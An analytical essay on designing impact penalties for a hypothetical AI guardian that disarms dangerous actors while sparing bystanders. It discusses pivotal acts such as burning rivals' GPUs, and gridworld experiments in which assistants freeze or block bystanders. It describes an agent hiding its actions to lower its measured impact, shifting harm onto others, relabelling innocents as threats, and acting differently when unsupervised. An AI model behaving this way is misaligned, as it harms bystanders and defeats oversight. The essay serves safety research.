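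Alternatively, the designer can give the weapon a weight of 0, whoever holds it, and keep every actor's other capabilities fully protected. The guardian then gains nothing by accusing the hospital, because the hospital can't make a weapon and all its real goals keep their full weight. At $p = 0.1$, the blackout has a penalty of 5.6 no matter whom the guardian accuses. This remedy also handles the base rate well. Removing a synthesiser has a penalty of 1, for the lost vaccine, so the guardian leaves a laboratory alone after one failed test, when the expected reward is 0.24, and acts after two, when it is 1.18.

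The guardian still has an incentive to stretch the description of the capability. If it can classify the hospital's diagnostics as weapons chemistry, it is relabelling again, this time goals instead of people. Someone other than the guardian has to write the description and decide the doubtful cases. These should be rarer than disputes over who is dangerous, which depend on hidden intentions.

An expiry date limits how long a mistaken label lasts. A label might lapse after 90 days, for example, unless fresh evidence renews it. Similarly, under the law of war, civilians who fight lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. If the guardian retested the 49.5 innocent laboratories when their labels lapsed, with a test as good as the second one above, it would clear 47 of them. But an expiry date helps only if the guardian can give back what it took. It can return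 a synthesiser from storage but not one that it has melted down, and a guardian that expects a label to lapse has a reason to do something permanent first. A dangerous group can also wait for its label to lapse.

The remedies complement each other fairly well. The exempt capability limits the harm from a wrong label, the outside list prevents the guardian from choosing its own targets, and the expiry date restores some of what is lost through the remaining errors.

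### Hiding behind bystanders

A dangerous actor can exploit the rule without concealing anything. At $p = 0.6$, removing X's synthesiser has a net penalty of −1, so a guardian that may carry out any plan scoring 0 or less is free to do it. Now let X run $k$ further services for bystanders on the same machine, such as blood tests for a clinic. If the guardian does nothing, each service has a 0.4 chance of surviving. Removing the synthesiser ends it for certain, so each service adds 0.4 to the penalty, which becomes

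$$-1 + 0.4k$$

The penalty is −0.2 with two services. With three it rises to 0.2, and the rule forbids the guardian's most precise plan. Seizing the laboratory or cutting the grid would end the same services, so the rule also protects X from those plans.

X needs more services to block the plan when the threat is more certain. At $p = 0.9$, it would need 26. Leaving the weapon out of the penalty also makes the plan harder to block, but at $p = 0.6$ it only raises the number of services needed from three to six. Putting a lower weight on X's own goals has a similarly limited effect, because the services belong to bystanders and keep their full weight. X doesn't have to be cunning to get this protection, since any laboratory that sells useful services will build it up in the ordinary course of business.

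*Human shields*, an entry in a guide to humanitarian law, distinguishes active shielding (moving civilians close to a military target) from passive shielding (moving the target close to civilians). X does some of both when it runs a clinic's blood tests and a weapons programme on one machine. Customary law prohibits shielding in every kind of armed conflict.

The harder problem is what the attacker may do once the defender has broken this rule. Under the 1977 protocol, the violation doesn't release the attacker from its duties towards civilians, but the target remains lawful. The attacker may strike if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the concrete military advantage, and must take precautions to spare them. As Bouchié de Belle explains, an advantage that justifies an attack when five people are shielding the target may not justify it when five hundred are. She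 accepts that a defender with enough shields can therefore protect a target in practice.

Other lawyers have tried to avoid this result. Some would leave the shields out of the calculation, and Yoram Dinstein would relax the test of what counts as excessive. Bouchié de Belle objects that both approaches make civilians suffer for someone else's wrong. She is equally critical of Eric David's view that the attacker should hold back whenever there are shields. She argues that this would reward the side that broke the law and encourage others to copy it.

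Her position suits a guardian quite well. The clinic's patients have done nothing wrong, so their blood tests should count in full, and X should not get automatic immunity by serving them. The law also has a deterrent that the penalty lacks, because using human shields in an international armed conflict is a war crime, and a commander who gains a military advantage this way may still go to prison. A guardian's operators would have to punish shielding some other way, such as by prosecuting X's directors, because no choice of weights will both protect the patients and make shielding useless.

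Dual-use objects raise a related difficulty. Under the protocol, an object becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action, for example through its use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A bridge that carries both tanks and school buses can qualify, and the attacker then considers the buses only when weighing the harm to civilians. A penalty on goal-agent pairs is more detailed, so the guardian can see which uses of the synthesiser it would have to preserve.

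The operators could often protect the clinic by arranging for another laboratory to take over the blood tests before the guardian removes the synthesiser. The clinic would then lose nothing, and the net penalty would return to −1 however many services X runs. But replacing services costs money and gives X time to finish the weapon. It would be cheaper to freeze the list of protected goals on the day the investigation starts, so that services X adds later don't count. But then a patient who signed up a day late would lose her protection because of something X did, which is the result Bouchié de Belle objects to.

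A dangerous actor can also turn the guardian against somebody else. Commenters on Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), an essay about how to stop dangerous AI projects, discussed a hypothetical system that would watch the internet for rogue AI and destroy the computers running it. One commenter, who designs secure systems, concluded that an attacker who broke into one of the monitoring machines could probably not take over the whole system, but might be able to send a false alert naming a location of their choice. The commenter suggested that people review the raw evidence before the system destroys anything, but conceded that the reviewers might not spot the forgery. Human approval of each action is a sensible safeguard here only if the reviewers have evidence that neither the guardian nor the attacker has selected.

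### Getting others to do the disarming

People react to what a guardian does, and the designer has to decide whether the penalty covers their reactions. Suppose $p = 0.6$ and the penalty counts only losses. If the guardian itself removes the synthesiser, the penalty is 2.0. It could instead give its evidence to the police, who would seize the whole laboratory and cause a loss of 3.4.

If the penalty covers only what the guardian does directly, telling the police has a penalty of 0. The guardian then prefers to tell them, even though this is the rougher plan, because somebody else carries it out. For the same reason, it might frighten the power company into cutting the grid. If the penalty covers everything that follows from the guardian's actions, telling the police has a penalty of 3.4, so the guardian does better to take the synthesiser itself without telling them.

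Turner described this trade-off before he designed AUP. He calls an agent clingy if it limits other people's effects on the world as well as its own, and says an agent is scapegoating if it shifts its impact onto others. In one example, an agent pushes a vase to the left, and a person who could not otherwise have reached it decides to break it. If we compare the outcome with a world in which the agent did nothing, the agent counts as responsible for the broken vase, so it has a reason to control what people do near vases. Turner worked out a more elaborate comparison that doesn't attribute the person's free choice to the agent, but an agent under that rule can threaten the person until they break the vase.

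He suspected that no neat formula would solve this, because the designer has to say which kinds of influence are acceptable. Forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase differs from doing something after which they happen to break it, but the difference is hard to express without making a value judgement.

Turner later argued that AUP avoids both problems, but a guardian's designer can't use this solution, because AUP measures only the agent's own abilities.

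Clinginess could lead a guardian to hide what it has done. Suppose that after it disarms X, ten harmless laboratories close because their owners fear they will be next. If the penalty counts those closures, the guardian has a reason to prevent them, and the easiest way may be to keep the disarmament secret. Turner lists such concealment among the ways an agent might reduce its measured impact. Secrecy would also prevent anyone from finding out if the guardian had disarmed the wrong laboratory.

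A workable compromise is to borrow from the law on accomplices. The guardian is held responsible for what others do if it ordered, paid, threatened or deceived them, but not for what they decide based on true information. It could then go to the police without penalty, but not blackmail the power company. The rule is weak against information that is true but one-sided. A guardian that told an angry crowd only where X's laboratory is would not have lied, so it would not be held responsible for what the crowd did.

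### Does planning to disarm rivals make things worse?

All the failures so far involve a guardian that already exists. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks that merely intending to build one can do harm, at least if an AI developer plans to use it to shut down its rivals by force.

Critch argues that if one laboratory intended to burn all the world's GPUs, all the others would fear that it might do something drastic and destroy the world by mistake. They would hurry to carry out their own versions of the plan first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to break into other companies and ignore national borders. Its chief executive could reasonably wonder whether one of them might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company. Critch thinks the members of such a team would struggle to cooperate with outsiders, and eventually with each other.

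He agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak act would stop every dangerous project, and he thinks humanity should have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency. But he wants many states and companies to build them in stages, which he calls a pivotal process, rather than have one institution carry out a pivotal act. His example is an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that would disable any machine that appears to be running a rogue AI. He also points out that a developer with surprising new capabilities can show them to influential outsiders and win support for regulation, so it doesn't have to do everything itself.

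Yudkowsky replied that this sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any sufficient plan would be. Critch proposed that humanity as a whole develop the emergency tools. Yudkowsky answered that getting governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, should be far easier, yet nobody had managed it.

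The strongest reply came from Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's. In his comments on Critch's essay, he argues that a project that renounces force may be less likely to cause a disaster itself and still leave the world more likely to suffer one. Similarly, when American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a faulty test would hurt somebody, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Bensinger expects that once anybody can build AGI, an AGI will destroy the world within a few years unless something stops it. He also expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so every additional institution that has to agree makes failure more likely.

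Bensinger objects that Critch encourages people to treat pivotal acts as shameful, though he has no objection to looking for pivotal processes. If a pivotal act turns out to be necessary, he would rather people had discussed it openly for years than improvised it in a hurry. He also thinks there may be gentler acts, such as running thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers, who could keep track of AI projects and intervene locally.

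Another commenter traced the disagreement to different expectations. People who think disaster is nearly certain by default, and that a few abrupt changes determine the course of history, will favour a decisive act, while those who expect many small changes to add up will not. The commenter put the chance that a planned pivotal act is the solution at 2–5%.

The two sides have since moved somewhat closer in practice. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes from an institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, but it relies on states acting together, as Critch wanted. Critch's objection is also much weaker against a guardian that governments openly authorise to stop pathogens, since few legitimate laboratories would have reason to fear it.

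Where the objection does apply, an impact penalty doesn't account for it. The inaction baseline starts when the guardian decides whether to act, so the forecast already includes any alarm the guardian has caused. Suppose X would attack with probability 0.3 if there were no guardian, and 0.6 once it fears being disarmed. At 0.3, removing the synthesiser has a net penalty of 0.5, so the rule forbids it. At 0.6, the net penalty is −1, so the rule allows it. The penalty therefore rewards the guardian for averting a danger it helped create. To correct for this, its operators must compare a world with the guardian to a world without it before building it.

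## Testing whether bystanders are spared

The laboratory example shows what each penalty would reward if the guardian calculated it correctly. A trained agent might behave differently, and only experiments can show how often bystanders would suffer. The best evidence on bystanders comes from studies of assistants that have nobody to disarm. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied an AI that helps one person, the user, while another, the bystander, pursues their own goal in the same small world. A 2026 revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, contains a theorem and 400 randomly generated worlds.

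### Disempowerment against a reference policy

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Yang and colleagues compare the assistant's learned policy, $\pi_A$, with a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, that stands for no assistance. In each state $s$ they estimate the bystander's empowerment, $E_B(s)$, as how much the bystander's next action reveals about where the bystander will be three steps later. They add this up over time, with a discount factor $\gamma$ for later steps:

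$$J_B(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t E_B(s_t)\Big], \qquad D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is above 0.

The theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's long-run empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lower the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be how much more often the assistant chooses such actions than the reference policy would, again with later steps discounted. Let $\epsilon$ be an upper limit on whatever the bystander gains from all the other differences between the two policies. Then

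$$D_B \ge \eta\,\delta_B - \epsilon$$

so the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever $\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon$. For example, if the assistant chooses six extra trade-off actions that each take at least 0.5 from the bystander, and the bystander gains at most 2 elsewhere, the bystander loses at least 1 overall.

The theorem does little more than add up losses. Nobody can know $\epsilon$ in advance, and it may have to be large, because each long-run value already includes later losses, so adding them up can count the same loss twice. But the theorem does show that the assistant's ability to block a doorway is harmless until the assistant blocks it more often than the reference policy would. The proof doesn't depend on the user's gain, so the inequality applies equally to a guardian that repeatedly chooses actions that make disarmament easier at a bystander's expense.

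### Four hundred small worlds

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a test suite of randomly generated five-by-five grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to their own goal, and neither one's reward depends on the other's. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. They tested both in 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities.

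| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, maximising the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's objective made no significant difference when it could only move neighbouring boxes, but mattered a great deal when it had greater abilities. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant trying to infer the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. An assistant that maximises empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it has less reason to interfere. It may also do less damage when it can move any box, because it has more ways to help the user.

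A guardian is probably closer to the 96% case. It has strong powers and one particular aim, and the ordinary activity of a town makes X harder to find.

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. The assistant that could freeze people did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

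The percentages depend on how Yang and colleagues generated the worlds. Their program boxes the user in at the start, so the assistant has a problem to fix, and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the bystander has a clear route that the assistant could block. An ordinary home or hospital might produce much lower rates.

The results also depend on the reference policy, which acts at random instead of doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the assistant left the box where it was. This counted as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander. The loss would have been zero if the baseline were inaction. But a random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander, so the 27% figure might well have been higher in a comparison with inaction.

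### Rewarding both people's empowerment

One possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this joint objective in 110 further layouts, in which each person had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

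The original version of the paper called this remedy very effective at preventing disempowerment, which seems overstated because the remedy made no detectable difference in about 50 layouts. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander's reward rose but the user's fell significantly.

Including bystanders in the objective does not by itself protect them, because a sum lets one person's gain offset another's loss, as the net penalty does. If an action gives the user 2 bits and takes 1 from the bystander, an assistant that weights them equally will choose it. A designer could raise the bystander's weight, but Yang and colleagues point out that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

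### What empowerment misses

Reachability measures whether somebody could still end up in a given state. Empowerment also depends on whether their own actions determine which state they reach. Suppose a woman in the town can work in any of four workshops, and a guardian replaces her choice with a daily lottery. She may still end up in any of the four, so a simple check of reachable states shows no loss, but her empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0. The penalty in the laboratory example would also detect this loss because it uses probabilities, and her chance of reaching each workshop when she wants to falls from 1 to 0.25.

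Empowerment can also be high when nothing a person wants is attainable. If the guardian closes all four workshops but lets the woman paint her door in any of a thousand colours, her empowerment rises from 2 bits to about 10. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a general version of this point:

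$$B \le I(G;\xi) \le \mathfrak{E}$$

$\mathfrak{E}$ is empowerment, and $B$ is a lower bound that rises with the goal-based power that Heitzig and Potham define. The middle term measures how much an observer could learn about the person's goal, $G$, by watching what happens, $\xi$. A person who can attain many goals must therefore have some empowerment, but empowerment doesn't guarantee that they can attain any. Even the middle term can be high when every attempt fails. If each of four buttons reliably opens the wrong door, an observer can still work out which door the person wanted.

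In simulations of random one-step worlds, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the three quantities agreed on the best state only about half the time. A test of a guardian should therefore measure bystanders' goals as well as their empowerment. For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest comparing how often people achieve their goals with how often they would by chance, which operators could estimate from logs.

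Yang and colleagues also had to simplify how people behave. Their bystander follows a fixed route-planning rule and never learns to avoid the assistant, whereas a real bystander might find a way around it or give up. Looking only three steps ahead misses slow losses, such as a clinic that closes months after its supplier does. To estimate someone's empowerment, the assistant also has to know which actions that person could take, which is easy in a grid but unrealistic for a whole town.

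### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to combine a dangerous actor, uninvolved bystanders and an agent that is penalised for taking away options. Klassen and colleagues' planning experiments and Craft-World have no dangerous actor. The game of tag has attackers, but the options they lose are not counted. The game characters that Guckelsberger and colleagues designed restrict a single player, and there are no bystanders. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with several agents that cause damage together, but no agent has to stop another.

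Data from real use don't fill the gap. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, leaves to future work how users might disempower other people through AI. It found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. If people approve of interactions that may weaken their own control, an operator's satisfaction with a guardian is poor evidence that the guardian spares bystanders.

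The impact-penalty test closest to disarmament is a task in SafeLife, a collection of worlds based on the Game of Life. The agent has to remove red cells, which roughly correspond to dangerous actors, without disturbing green ones, which correspond to bystanders. Turner and colleagues found that AUP removed red cells about as well as an agent with no penalty, but reduced the damage to green cells by only a quarter. A simpler penalty on any change from the starting state protected the green cells much better but earned less reward, perhaps partly because it also penalised removing red cells. The cells have no goals and can't fight back, so the task leaves out most of what makes disarmament hard.

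CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated computer network, includes the kinds of agents this test needs. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes blue agents that defend the network against red attackers while green agents, the ordinary users, try to work. Blocking a connection or restoring a machine can stop an attack, but it also interrupts the users, and the defenders lose points for that. However, the red agents have no harmless goals to preserve, and the penalty covers lost service rather than lost options.

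The challenge also shows how measurements of bystanders' losses can go wrong. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found that the score adds users' losses to the damage attackers do, so a defender that shuts out its users could get the same score as one that lets attackers in. They also found that the function meant to break the score down by machine fails with an error. The simulator also silently discards orders to a defender that is still busy. When Rice and colleagues had a simple supervisor order repairs, only 60.5% of its orders ran with one defender and 35.8% with another. Before they noticed that orders were being discarded, they had concluded that the second defender was harder to direct.

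Scores also varied by chance. Two identical defenders could differ by up to 14.9 points on the same 100 episodes, more than the 4.65 points separating the top two entries on the leaderboard.

### A proposed test

The missing experiment could extend Disempower-Grid. The numbers in the proposal below are suggestions, and a research team should settle them before training anything.

Each world contains a guardian, a target and four bystanders, all of whom need machines to reach their goals. The target's dangerous goal requires three machines. Overlap is the smallest number of harmless goals that depend on any one of those three, and it takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 6. At 0, the guardian can disarm the target without hurting anybody. At 6, every machine it could remove serves at least six harmless goals.

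The guardian can remove a machine, lock a building, freeze a person, cut the power or do nothing. In some layouts it can also supervise a machine so that people can use it only for harmless goals. Blunter actions should take less effort, so that a guardian without a penalty prefers them. Every layout should have at least one plan that works. The worlds are small enough for a computer to check all the short plans and find the smallest loss of harmless options that disarmament requires. The guardian's harm score is any loss of those options beyond this minimum.

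The experiment would compare the two-sided, losses-only and net penalties, each in four versions: with no exception, with the dangerous goal left out, with a weight of 0.25 on the target's goals, and with both exceptions. Researchers would tune $\lambda$ the same way for all twelve, on separate layouts. They should also train a guardian with no penalty and one with a short list of forbidden actions, such as cutting the power. If the list protects bystanders as well as the penalties do, there is little reason to use the more complicated penalties.

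The laboratory example already predicts part of the outcome. At $p = 0.9$, if the guardian has to act, all four versions of the two-sided penalty favour the blackout, while all eight versions of the other penalties favour removing the synthesiser. Worlds like the laboratory therefore can't show whether a losses-only or a net penalty is better, so the test also needs layouts that target each rule's known weakness.

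| Layout | Rule under pressure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| An attack is almost certain | Two-sided penalty | The guardian chooses the most destructive plan |
| An attack is almost certain, and the guardian must take one harmless goal from the target or two from bystanders | Losses-only penalty | It takes the bystanders' goals |
| One of ten identical laboratories is dangerous, and thirty bystander goals are at risk | Net penalty | It closes all ten |
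| A second recipe for the weapon falls outside the excluded description | Dangerous goal left out | The target uses the second recipe |
| Some of the target's staff know nothing about the weapon | Low weight on the target | They lose harmless goals that a slower plan would have spared |

### Measuring the outcome

After the guardian finishes, the researchers save a copy of the world and give it to a new attacker trained only to reach the dangerous goal. The attacker gets more time than the guardian's forecast covered. This tests whether the guardian has disarmed the target or merely delayed it.

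Starting from the same copy, each bystander tries to reach each of its goals, and the target tries to reach its harmless ones. The researchers record how often each agent succeeds and how much empowerment it has left. They compare the bystanders' results with those from two other worlds. In the first, the guardian does nothing and the target may attack. In the second, there is no guardian and the target never attacks, so any difference from that world is something the guardian itself took away. The results should include the worst-off bystander, since an average can hide one who lost everything.

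The guardian shouldn't know exactly how the researchers will judge it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each test world a performance function that the agent never sees, separate from the reward it learns from. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) explains that it would be trivial to teach an agent to avoid the particular side effects in the test. The researchers should therefore leave half the harmless goals off the list that the penalty uses. If the guardian protects only the listed half, it will probably do badly in a real town, where no list is complete.

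| Measure | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The new attacker reaches the dangerous goal | In none of 300 layouts | In more than 3 |
| Bystanders' losses beyond the unavoidable | At most 0.1 goals per layout on average, and never more than one for any person | More than 0.5 on average, or no fewer than with an unpenalised guardian |
| The target's harmless goals | It keeps at least 90% of those that the gentlest working plan would leave | It keeps fewer than half |
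| Layouts in which $p$ is 0 | The guardian takes nothing from anyone in at least 99% | It takes something in more than 5% |

Results between the two columns would be inconclusive. If the attacker fails in all 300 layouts, the researchers can be about 95% confident that its true success rate is below 1%.

A guardian has to meet each of the four standards separately, rather than earn one combined score as in CAGE 4. A guardian that always blacks out the town could meet the standard for the dangerous goal, and one that never acts would take nothing from anyone.

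A rule that meets all four standards at every level of overlap would be a success for option penalties. If it succeeds only at an overlap of 0, the penalty can guide a guardian to a harmless plan when one exists, but designers can't yet trust it to limit harm when some is unavoidable. If the twelve penalised guardians do no better than the guardian with a list of forbidden actions, the approach has failed in the setting that should suit it best.

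Each guardian should then face targets and bystanders that adapt. The target could learn to hide machines or offer services to bystanders, and the bystanders could learn to look for substitutes. Results can depend heavily on the opponent. In CAGE 4, both defenders that Rice and colleagues tested lost about six times as many points against an attacker they designed to do more damage. The guardian could also be tested in a world like the one Leike and colleagues built, where a supervisor is present only half the time and the agent can tell. A guardian that spares bystanders only when the supervisor is present should fail this test.

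The experiment needs only modest compute. Training one assistant in one Disempower-Grid world takes about three minutes on a single graphics card. Training twelve guardians on 300 layouts, with five runs for each combination, would take about 900 hours on one card, or a few days on ten. Larger worlds, adaptive opponents and the new attackers would increase this, perhaps several times over.

Leike and colleagues regard gridworlds as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves in a simple setting is unlikely to behave well in a complicated one. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, particularly for a guardian much more capable than these small agents. If a rule passes, researchers could next test it in a modified version of CAGE 4 where the attackers also run legitimate services on the machines they use. The researchers would report the users' losses separately from the attackers'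 success.
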